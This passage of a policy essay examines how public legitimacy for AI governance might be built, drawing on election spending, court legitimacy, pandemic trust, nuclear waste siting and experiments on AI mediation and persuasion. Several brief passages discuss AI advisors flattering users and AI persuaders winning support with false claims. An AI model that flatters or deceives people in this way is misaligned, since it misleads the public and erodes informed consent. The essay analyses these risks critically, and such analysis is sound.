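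*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Ambitious legislators might conclude that writing an AI bill is politically risky, and a count of defeated bills would not include the ones they decided not to write.

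Still, the campaign for state laws may not have caused this spending. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish opponents and reward allies. AI companies with billions of dollars at stake would probably have tried something similar as soon as any government looked likely to regulate them. If so, waiting to campaign for state laws would only have delayed the opposition, and the industry would have been richer by then.

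Bores replied that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He had an obvious reason to say this after losing, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Neither side's money seems to have had much effect. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, in an election that was bad for Republicans generally, so Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

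Fears that campaigning would make AI safety partisan have only partly come true. The sharpest conflict so far has been between the Trump administration and the states, including some run by Republicans. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks, though. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, but that was before Wiener added the transparency rules. New York's Senate voted 58 to 1 for the RAISE amendments, which weakened the law.

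Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, recommends building relationships early but holding back specific proposals for governing superintelligence. Leicht argues that nobody yet knows enough to write good ones and that people have easily misread the early attempts. Leicht would rather work with unions and political parties on problems such as job losses before positions harden. This would avoid some of the backlash, but partners who never fight for a bill together learn less about who will stay after a defeat. Leicht assumes that years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and says the argument doesn't apply to a rapid intelligence explosion. If one happens, a coalition that held back its proposals may not have time to pass them.

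## How public acceptance is built and what it does

A coalition can pass a law by a single vote, but the people who opposed it still have to live under it. They may obey it, evade it, or elect someone who promises to repeal it. Their choice depends partly on whether they consider the law legitimate, which they can do without approving of it.

Approval means liking a decision. A driver may disapprove of a speed limit because she thinks it is too low, but still treat it as legitimate because she accepts that the council had the right to set it. A poll in which 70% of people wanted to pause AI development would measure approval, but it would be poor evidence of what the other 30% would do once a pause began, or what the 70% would do once it made them worse off.

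In the 1960s the political scientist David Easton distinguished diffuse support, which is lasting goodwill toward an institution, from specific support, which is satisfaction with what it is doing now. During an intelligence explosion a government would probably have to make many unfamiliar decisions quickly, and it would get some of them wrong. A government with only specific support might not survive its first bad decision.

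Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished between legitimacy based on participation and legitimacy based on results. People may accept a decision because they or their representatives helped to make it, or because the institution behind it has a record of solving their problems. A new AI regulator would find both difficult, because participation takes time and a new body has no record. Even a very good regulator's successes would mostly be accidents it prevented, which voters can't see.

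### What courts gain with age

Courts are useful for studying diffuse support because judges can't enforce their own rulings. *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts* (Gibson, Caldeira and Baird, 1998) used surveys from 18 countries, many of which had only recently set up their high courts, to compare people's awareness of the court, satisfaction with its decisions and diffuse support for it. Surveys usually measure diffuse support with questions such as whether it would be better to abolish a court that kept making unpopular decisions.

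People tended to give a court credit for decisions they liked without penalising it for those they disliked. The link between satisfaction and diffuse support was generally stronger for older courts. Gibson and colleagues think this is most likely because an older court has had time to please one group after another. The finding concerns how well a court turns satisfaction into lasting goodwill, not how much support it has.

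An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a court makes one famous decision every two years, each decision pleases a random 40% of the public, and nobody forgets a decision they liked. After three decisions, 78% of people have had at least one they liked. After five, or about a decade, 92% have. But if the same 40% win every time, the figure stays at 40% however old the court gets. On this account, a court's age matters less than how many decisions people notice and how varied the winners are. A new AI regulator might therefore build up goodwill faster than a court if it made frequent decisions that ordinary people noticed and that did not always favour the same side.

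The evidence for this is indirect. Gibson and colleagues compared old and new courts at roughly one point in time rather than following the same courts as they aged. Old courts also tend to be in old democracies, and governments may have abolished or rebuilt the courts that never won much support. The surveys are from the 1990s, long before the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, so they can't show how much public anger a court can face before it loses its support.

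Familiarity may also help. Valdini and Shortell (2019) describe a prominent theory that people support a court more as they get to know it. James Gibson made the same argument on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, and cited the disputed presidential election of 2000 as an outstanding example of what legitimacy can do. The Supreme Court effectively settled that election, and the public accepted its ruling. But people who already respect courts may be more willing to read about them, which could also explain the link between knowledge and support.

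### Trust during the COVID-19 pandemic

Before 2020, experts had scored many countries on how ready they were for a pandemic, and two of the best-known measures were the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation and the Global Health Security Index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study in *The Lancet*, checked whether such scores predicted how 177 countries and territories fared between January 2020 and September 2021.

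The researchers first adjusted each country's estimated infection rate for conditions that a government can't easily change, such as altitude, season, income and population density. They then tested 28 factors that governments can influence, one at a time. Testing so many raises the chance of a fluke, so they required much stronger statistical evidence than usual. They ran the same tests on the death rate among infected people, after adjusting it for age and several health risks.

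The preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either outcome. Burundi and the Dominican Republic, for example, scored low but had few infections and deaths after the adjustments. Two kinds of trust, however, were associated with lower infection rates.

| | Trust in government | Trust in other people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the differences in infection rates it accounted for | 7.4% | 16.5% |
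| Estimated fall in global infections if every country had at least Denmark's level | 12.9% | 40.3% |
| Uncertainty range for that estimate | 5.7–17.8% | 24.3–51.4% |

About three-quarters of countries had less trust than Denmark. The estimated falls assume that trust caused the difference. The two figures come from separate calculations, so they can't be added together.

Neither kind of trust was linked to the death rate among people who had caught the virus. This would make sense if trust works by changing behaviour, since trusting others does little for a patient already in hospital. Among richer countries, those with more trust also had higher vaccination rates. But trust was already linked to fewer infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were available, and phone data did not show that people in high-trust countries cut their travel more. Nobody has fully explained how trust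 would have reduced infections in that period.

Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to find causes. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption, which had its own, smaller association with infections, so some of the apparent effect of trust may come from lower corruption. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have trusted their government more because it was handling the pandemic well. The background conditions left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained.

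Two other studies make the finding more credible. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also found lower mortality where trust was higher, and it used surveys from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic can't have influenced the answers. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, looked mainly at advanced countries and found fewer deaths where people had more trust in government and in each other. Casey found little sign that authoritarian governments did better than high-trust societies.

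A pandemic response needs nearly everyone to cooperate. Some decisions about AI would too, such as asking the public to go without AI services they rely on while engineers deal with an emergency. An order to stop training a model needs only a few companies to cooperate, but the public could still undo it through elections, lawsuits and pressure on politicians. Attempts to bury nuclear waste are a closer comparison for that kind of decision.

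### Two places to bury nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. In the 1980s Finland and the United States were looking for somewhere to bury it deep underground. Finland eventually got a town to agree, while the US chose a site and overruled the state that objected.

Finland's search for a site to dispose of spent nuclear fuel began badly. In 1983 the government decided that a site should be ready to choose by the end of 2000. The power company TVO searched the country and announced in 1986 that it would investigate a site in the municipality of Ikaalinen. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, 2021) describes how local resistance, and media attention after the Chernobyl accident, stopped the work before it had properly begun. The law required only the landowner's permission, but TVO concluded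 that it also needed local political support.

A 1987 law gave the host municipality a veto. That year TVO named five new sites, including Olkiluoto in the municipality of Eurajoki, where it already ran a nuclear power plant. Eurajoki did not want the waste and had said so in its strategic plan in 1982 and in later documents. At the government's request, TVO and the municipality set up a committee where local politicians and officials could question the company about its drilling and tell it what residents thought.

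By the mid-1990s Eurajoki had changed its position. It signed a cooperation agreement with TVO in 1995 and began to bargain. In March 1999 it asked the government for a higher rate of property tax on the repository, and six months later the government proposed one. The council accepted the repository in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, and parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 to 3, according to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*. Posiva is the waste company that TVO owns jointly with another power company.

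Finland's government granted its spent fuel repository an operating licence on 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began (eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026)). No other country has licensed a spent fuel repository to operate. The operator, Posiva, still has to finish its tests and has given no date for burying the first canister, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

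In 1987, the US Congress decided to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a nuclear waste site and to stop work at every other candidate site (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal*). Nevadans often call the law the "Screw Nevada Bill". A state could object within 60 days of being chosen, but Congress could then overrule it within 90 days (PolicyRisk).

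Nevada's governor objected to the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site on 8 April 2002. Congress overruled the state, by 306 votes to 117 in the House (Las Vegas Sun, 2002) and 60 to 39 in the Senate (AIP, *Senate Vote Allows Yucca Mountain Project to Proceed*, 2002). The resulting law (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107-200*, 2002) took effect on 23 July, 15 weeks after the governor's objection. But from 2009 the Obama administration's budget proposals gave the project no money, and the site is now unfinished and abandoned, as the Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026) reports.

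| | Finland | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who could object | Host municipality | Host state |
| Could the national government overrule it? | No | Yes, by a vote of both houses of Congress |
| Local decision | Accepted in 2000 | Refused in 2002 |
| Time from choosing the site for study to the local decision | 13 years | 15 years |
| Position in late 2026 | Licensed, not yet operating | Abandoned |

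More analysis would probably not have saved the Yucca Mountain project. In 2001 the Energy Department reported that it had found no "showstoppers" at the site, and President George W. Bush concluded that the science was sound. The Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects disagrees, citing earthquakes and the risk of contaminated water, and calls Congress's 1987 choice of the site political. Even if the federal scientists were right, Nevadans had a good reason to doubt a favourable study that arrived after Congress had ruled out every other site.

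### Did the veto make the difference?

Finland may have succeeded because of where it proposed the repository rather than how it sought consent. Eurajoki already had a nuclear power plant, whereas Nevada has none, and in 2010 TVO and Posiva supplied almost a third of the town's tax revenue. Jalonen (2014) attributes the town's acceptance partly to jobs and to trust built by years of well-run reactors. Kari, Kojo and Litmanen (2010), in *Community divided*, found that residents who expected the repository to be good for the town were more willing to accept it. Posiva had four candidate sites by 1999, and it concluded that the main difference between them was that the two towns with nuclear plants would be more willing hosts.

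Eurajoki already had the plant and its tax revenue in the 1980s, when it was saying no, so neither can fully explain why it later agreed. The veto seems to have helped by making the company bargain with the town. Kari and colleagues list it among the sources of Eurajoki's power in those negotiations. Talking is also less risky for a town that can still refuse at the end.

Many residents never came to like the repository. One survey found 42% in favour and 36% against. The residents who were against it are a better test of legitimacy than those in favour, because they disliked the decision but mostly did not fight it. Some may just have been tired of the subject after decades of living beside reactors.

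Sweden has reached a similar point with much more participation. The town of Östhammar used money from a national waste fund to hire its own experts, trained its councillors in subjects from chemistry to ethics, and once held a consultation tour with 50 stops. Eurajoki left safety to the national regulator and focused on its own finances. In Scharpf's terms, Östhammar's consent owes more to participation and Eurajoki's to results. Östhammar began studying the idea in 1995 and approved it in 2020, taking about twice as long as Eurajoki, although the two countries' licensing rules also differ.

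Local consent matters especially when a decision has to last. Posiva expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s, a period of about 25 four-year parliaments. If each parliament had a 95% chance of leaving the project alone (an invented figure), the project would have a 28% chance of surviving them all. At 99%, the chance would be 78%. A pause in AI development might have to last only a few years, but in the US even that could mean surviving a change of president.

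### Whom Americans trust to govern AI

By this standard, the US government is poorly placed to make lasting decisions about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. YouGov (2026), a poll from the same month, found that 58% had little or no trust in AI itself.

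The split by party is more informative than the totals. The table gives the percentage of people with little or no confidence, as reported in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

| | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| Government, 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
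| Companies, 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies, 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans. Diffuse support would have changed much less, because it doesn't depend on who is in charge. Many Americans seem to have been judging the administration, and the next election could reverse the figures again. Still, most Democrats in 2024 and most Republicans in 2026 lacked confidence even though the president was from their own party.

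In a University of Pennsylvania survey, nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities in both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Weingarten (2026), in *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows*). Some of the distrust may be a reaction to that inaction. If so, a regulator that visibly did its job could win people's trust. These polls are all American, and opinion in other countries may be quite different.

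Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, wants to build institutions with bipartisan support before a crisis arrives. Watney argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that if an idea becomes too closely tied to one faction, the other side will often define itself against it, and the next administration will gut whatever the last one built. Watney has a stake in the argument, since the piece is recruiting people for this work, but the Pew figures fit it well.

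One of Watney's suggestions is an AI version of the National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigates American plane crashes. Such a body seems well suited to earning diffuse support, because people could compare its published findings with later events, and it would find fault with different companies in different cases. It could also start by investigating minor accidents, years before anyone needed to trust its findings on a major one.

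### Can anyone build trust in time?

A serious weakness in the case for building acceptance early is that trust may take generations to form. Finland and Sweden were high-trust societies long before they began looking for sites to bury nuclear waste. In the COVID-19 study, trust in other people had about three times the estimated effect of trust in government, and no agency knows how to build trust between people by a set date. If this kind of trust comes from a country's history, each country will enter an intelligence explosion with roughly the level of trust it has now.

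This is probably right for trust between strangers, at least over five or ten years. Bollyky and colleagues recommend sustained investment in trust between crises, but they don't estimate how long the investment takes to work.

Trust in a single institution can change faster. Kari and colleagues report that Eurajoki's residents strongly trust the national nuclear safety regulator but see the government as far less trustworthy. National culture can't explain that gap, because people in one town share it. It also can't explain why the same country produced a failure in Ikaalinen in 1986 and a yes vote in Eurajoki 14 years later.

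The regulator has given people reasons to trust it. It and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the repository since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). That is about ten people working full time. The government first wanted the regulator's opinion on the operating licence by the end of 2023, but the regulator didn't deliver its favourable opinion until August 2026. Whatever caused the delay, residents could see that a finished, expensive facility had to wait for the regulator's approval.

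Trust has sometimes recovered within a single emergency. Bollyky and colleagues credit the end of the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 to officials who rebuilt public trust in the response. In Liberia, officials trained pastors, imams and youth leaders to visit households every day and look for sick people. In Sierra Leone, local liaison teams made people more willing to accept vaccine trials. Bollyky and colleagues mention these cases only briefly and don't compare them with places without such efforts, so the cases are weaker evidence than Eurajoki.

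In both countries, officials relied on people the community already knew. In Finland, Posiva could similarly rely on a respected regulator and a plant with a good record. Extending existing trust seems much quicker than creating it. New York and California may benefit from this because they gave AI oversight to a financial regulator and an emergency office that already existed. But lawmakers may have chosen these agencies for simpler reasons, such as cost. A good reputation for supervising banks also might not convince anyone that an agency understands AI.

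Even the quicker kind of acceptance may take too long to build. Eurajoki took about eight years to drop its opposition and nearly 13 to vote. Lizka guessed that research capacity would surge in about five years, and Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance of AI starting to improve itself within one or two years. On those timelines, a regulator that opened tomorrow would have only a short record when it faced its hardest decisions.

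A government can create a consent rule faster than it can build a reputation. Finland created its veto with one law, after which any company that wanted to bury nuclear waste needed a town's consent. Legislators could give the public or its representatives a similar right over some decisions about AI, for example by requiring a vote before a government extends emergency powers over AI companies. People would have more reason to trust such a right if they had already seen a government accept a refusal, which is a reason to use it first on a minor decision.

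## What AI can supply and what it cannot

A right to refuse gives people a reason to trust a decision, but somebody still has to draft the proposal, hear the objections and look for a version that most people can accept. AI systems can already do much of this. If they could do all of it, and also check that everyone kept to the result, most social preparation could wait until such systems were available.

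### Deals that machines could find and enforce

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for starting early, but it also contains much of the best case for waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some deals that would benefit everyone never happen because the parties can't prove they will keep them. All major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, for example, but it is very hard to check that nobody is making them. A large workforce of AI "brokers" could look for deals nobody has noticed, and the AI delegates described earlier could negotiate them and then forget each side's secrets.

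The forgetting matters because the other side in a negotiation can exploit honesty. Suppose one government would accept an arms treaty with as few as six inspections a year, and its rival would tolerate up to ten. Neither wants to admit its limit, so the first demands 15 and the second offers three. The talks may collapse even though anything from six to ten would suit both. Two AI delegates could compare the real limits, settle on eight and delete everything except the agreement.

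Even in this simple case, if the delegates always split the difference, the first government can work out from the agreed eight inspections that its rival would have gone up to ten. A government can also lie to its own delegate. If the first government claimed to need eight inspections instead of six, it would get nine. But if its rival also lied and claimed a limit of seven, the delegates would find no overlap and report that no deal was possible. To prevent this, each delegate would have to read its own government's files, and the other side would need some way to confirm that it had.

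A more ambitious idea is to use AI to enforce treaties. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries with automated militaries could build a treaty's limits into the machines, or that third-party "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement between two rivals. Better detection alone would help a lot. A government that stands to gain 10 by cheating will hold back if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 10. If inspectors catch 30% of violations, the penalty has to be just over 33, but if AI monitoring catches 90%, just over 11 is enough.

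A treaty bot would replace trust rather than create it, which would be just as good for many purposes. A country that is safe from a surprise attack has most of what it wanted, whether or not it trusts its neighbour.

The governments would still have to trust the machine. Either side could try to tamper with its construction, chips or updates. In one respect a machine is easier to trust than a human inspector, because both governments could test it on thousands of simulated violations first. They would then need to confirm that the system in use was the one they had tested.

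MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that machine-enforced agreements could last indefinitely even if both parties came to regret them. A sensible treaty would therefore let some person or body change the terms, and the rivals would have to agree on who that was. None of these proposals has been tested. They suggest that AI could make some deals possible with much less trust than they need today, but the rivals would first have to agree on the system.

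### If everyone had a wise advisor

Goldhaber makes a similar case for whole populations in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. Suppose nearly everyone has an AI advisor that reasons well, and the advisors share methods, so people can trust the reasoning of one another's advisors. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion really is dangerous, the advisors would explain this to their users, and each user could infer that everyone else was hearing much the same thing. Goldhaber thinks this shared knowledge could set off a cascade in which a large majority comes to oppose racing to build superintelligence. Governments with such advisors would also understand one another's positions better and be less likely to start a conflict by mistake.

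A cascade like this could do in weeks what campaigners have spent years attempting. It would also get around a common problem for coalitions, which is that people who privately agree don't know how many others do.

The argument depends on people trusting their advisors and on the advisors deserving that trust. Goldhaber lists several ways this could fail. Advisors might tell people what they want to hear, and the companies that build them have a reason to play down catastrophic risks. It may be too hard to check whether advice is wise. Trustworthy advisors might take longer to build than merely clever ones, and so arrive too late. And a developer who designed an advisor to promote a particular policy, even a good one, would destroy the trust that made it useful.

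People can also agree about a danger but disagree about who should make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Two people may be convinced by their advisors that AI development should slow down, yet disagree about whether their own country or company should go first.

### AI as a mediator

Mediation is where AI has come closest to replacing people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on 5,734 people in the UK.

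Each member of a small group first wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted a set of statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then treated these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the winners. The members ranked those, criticised the top-ranked one and received a revised version. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

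Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups also ended up less divided than they began. The preference was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who favoured the AI statements at just over 56%. But the experiments took place in April and May 2023 and used the language model Chinchilla, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Language models have improved so much since then that a new version would probably do better.

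The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Some of the same researchers have since considered how to use that speed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys after many rounds of public consultation. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years. With AI mediation, 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters.

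That would take 111 group statements, which a machine could write in minutes. But at 15 minutes each, the residents would spend a total of at least 250 hours on the first stage alone. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, AI speeds up the mediator but doesn't reduce the work for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

The machine is not inherently neutral either. In its first round, it weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after processing the criticisms it gave minorities more than their share. Its designers can adjust this by changing how it counts the predicted votes, so people who disagree about a policy could also disagree about the settings. Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that a system that searches for agreement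 may limit people's freedom to argue a question out for themselves.

Another limitation matters more for social preparation: participants dealt only with the mediator, never with each other. This made it easier to be frank, but it also means that a group can finish with an excellent statement without learning who would stand by it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise gives people little chance to develop trust, empathy or a habit of returning favours. They call it an open question whether people need these to keep accepting a policy and carry it out.

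### When finding the deal is not enough

An angry dispute between two people is a harder test of AI mediation than a discussion of the voting age. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. An AI system always played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and the rest had none.

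The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers also expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI spoke, as scored by another AI model. The human mediators had no such effect. There were signs that the AI helped people reach better deals when their priorities differed, though the result for the two sides' combined gains fell just short of statistical significance.

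But somebody still walked away in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human one. Each group had only about 50 disputes, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with AI mediation lowering the share of failed talks by up to about 30 percentage points compared with human mediation, or raising it by up to about eight.

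In one of the failed disputes, the human mediator suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a refund, and both sides agreed to that part. But the buyer refused to apologise, and the seller gave up, saying "I don't negotiate with customers like this." A better mediator might have rescued the deal, but would not have needed to discover it, because it had already been proposed.

The experiment gives limited guidance about diplomats. The human mediators were novices, and a professional might have done much better. The sellers had never dealt with the buyer before and would not again, whereas governments have a shared history and must keep dealing with each other. Hale and Gratch also gave the mediator each side's true priorities, which real negotiators often hide. Even so, the results suggest that AI is already good at finding compromises and calming people down, but may be less good at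 getting them to agree.

### Who will join a discussion run by AI?

AI can mediate only between people who take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 people in Germany about 12 tasks in running a public discussion, such as choosing topics, checking facts and summarising arguments. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, with a human in charge of three chosen at random and AI in charge of the other three.

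People were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. Both drops were small. Willingness fell by 0.30 points, about 15% of its standard deviation (a measure of how much the answers varied), and expected quality fell by about 22% of its standard deviation. Respondents were especially wary of letting AI summarise and combine arguments, which the Habermas Machine did well.

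These findings are compatible, because the British participants had used the machine and the Germans had only read a description. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more supportive, but people have to decide whether to take part before they have that experience.

The penalty was also larger among people who thought AI risky than among those who thought it would greatly benefit society, who showed little or none. This would be a particular problem for decisions about AI. If a government used AI to run a public consultation on whether to pause AI development, the people most worried about AI would be the most likely to stay away, and they would have good grounds to question the result.

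### How well AI persuades

A government that couldn't persuade sceptics to join a discussion might try to win them over directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and how much further AI shifted them.

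| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | Extra effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the issues. Forty-three of the debaters later spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and still lost to it by about four points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

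AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered in under a second with nearly 300 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which covers 76,977 British participants and 707 political issues, also found that AI was more persuasive when it included more information, and that tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less.

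So these systems change people's minds without building a relationship with them or even knowing much about them. But they were compared only with human persuaders who were strangers to the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts, such as a friend or a doctor. Comparing AI with a union leader talking to members, or a minister who has dealt with the same foreign counterpart for years, would better test whether it can replace social preparation.

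### Support is not the same as consent

If a government used such a system to win public backing for a pause in AI development, much of the support might disappear before the pause ended. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, and AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers repeated that test after about four and a half months. Frequent conversations might keep people persuaded for longer, but nobody has tested this.

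Even if the support lasted, it would be approval, not legitimacy. A government that won over half its opponents would disappoint fewer people, but the other half would have no more reason to obey than before, and might have less if they believed an AI had persuaded their neighbours.

Consent is permission that someone could have refused. People can consent to things they haven't been persuaded to like, as many do when they accept an election result. They can also favour something without having consented to it, because nobody asked them.

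Persuasion doesn't automatically invalidate consent. An election is still valid when one party had better canvassers, and it would be odd to hold AI to a stricter standard than human campaigners. Some of the AI models in these experiments also made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did, so a voter might come away better informed.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Someone who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about it hasn't given proper consent, and the same seems true of a voter misled by a government's AI. Participants also weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine, which is reasonable in research but would be hard to defend in a government. A government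 might lose little persuasiveness by disclosing this, since earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive.

Support won with AI therefore confers the most legitimacy when the claims are true, people know they are talking to an AI, opponents have equally good systems, and the government then faces a vote it could lose. Equal access may be the hardest of these conditions to arrange. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that extra training made models much more persuasive, so whoever has access to that training could have an advantage. Companies could also decide which positions their models will argue for.

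### What people have to provide themselves

The Habermas Machine already works by predicting how people will vote. A future system might predict with near certainty that a town council would accept a nuclear waste repository by 20 votes to 7. If the government relied on this prediction and skipped the vote, it would take away the council's power to refuse, which Eurajoki used to bargain for better terms. The prediction might also stop being true once the councillors learned that they would not get a vote.

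People can delegate their consent, however, as they do when they elect a representative or give a relative power of attorney. *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf. If someone freely chooses such a representative and can overrule or dismiss it, its agreement might reasonably count as theirs. This could save a great deal of time. But public opinion may not be ready for it. A survey in Britain and Japan found people open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to giving machines democratic decisions, according to *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*

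A record of kept promises also has to come from the party that made the promises. AI can document the record and make it harder to fake. It might let rivals exchange checked reports every week instead of every year. But a patient cheat would send harmless reports for a year, so 52 weekly reports are much weaker evidence than 52 years of good behaviour.

Accountability means that someone has to answer for a decision and can lose something if it was bad. A minister can lose an election, and a company can pay damages. An AI system may be able to explain its advice better than any minister, but it has no office or money to lose, so whoever chose to rely on it has to answer for the result.

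### Do people trust chatbots more than politicians?

If people trusted AI enough, they might not insist on providing these things themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* adds that family doctors and public research institutions are the only groups people trust more than their chatbots.

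It isn't clear what the 58% measures. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes it as the share of people who think AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes it as the share who trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials. The newsletter's version seems more likely, since the Collective Intelligence Project did ask that question and its main report puts the share who prefer AI's decisions at only 37%. The difference matters because people can trust a chatbot to act in their interests without wanting it to govern them.

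The project also collected its answers through an AI-based online interface, which may have put off people who dislike AI. Most people in the American YouGov poll, by contrast, had little or no trust in AI.

Chatbots may also compare well with governments mainly because trust in governments is low. AP-NORC (2026) found that only 44% of Americans have at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the figure fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats and rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans. An AI advisor run by a federal agency would probably face some of this partisan distrust.

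Two further findings give reason to doubt that trust in chatbots would survive a hard decision. About 55% of people in the global surveys trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. And 44.5% said they felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to AI, while 4.8% felt less certain. Some of those who felt more certain may have learned something that supported their view. But if people trust chatbots partly because chatbots agree with them, they might stop trusting them the first time they get unwelcome advice.

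### Trusting the advisor takes time too

An AI advisor can help only those who listen to it, so the plan to let AI build trust later depends on people already trusting the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some decision-makers to be slow to use good AI advice because they don't know or trust the technology. Others may follow only the advice that appeals to them, and both problems take time to fix.

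Some of this trust could come quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could earn it by making forecasts that people can check. If an AI advisor made 1,000 forecasts about unrelated events in the next month and 80% came true, its users would know its accuracy on such questions to within about 2.5 percentage points. A human expert might need decades to build a record like that.

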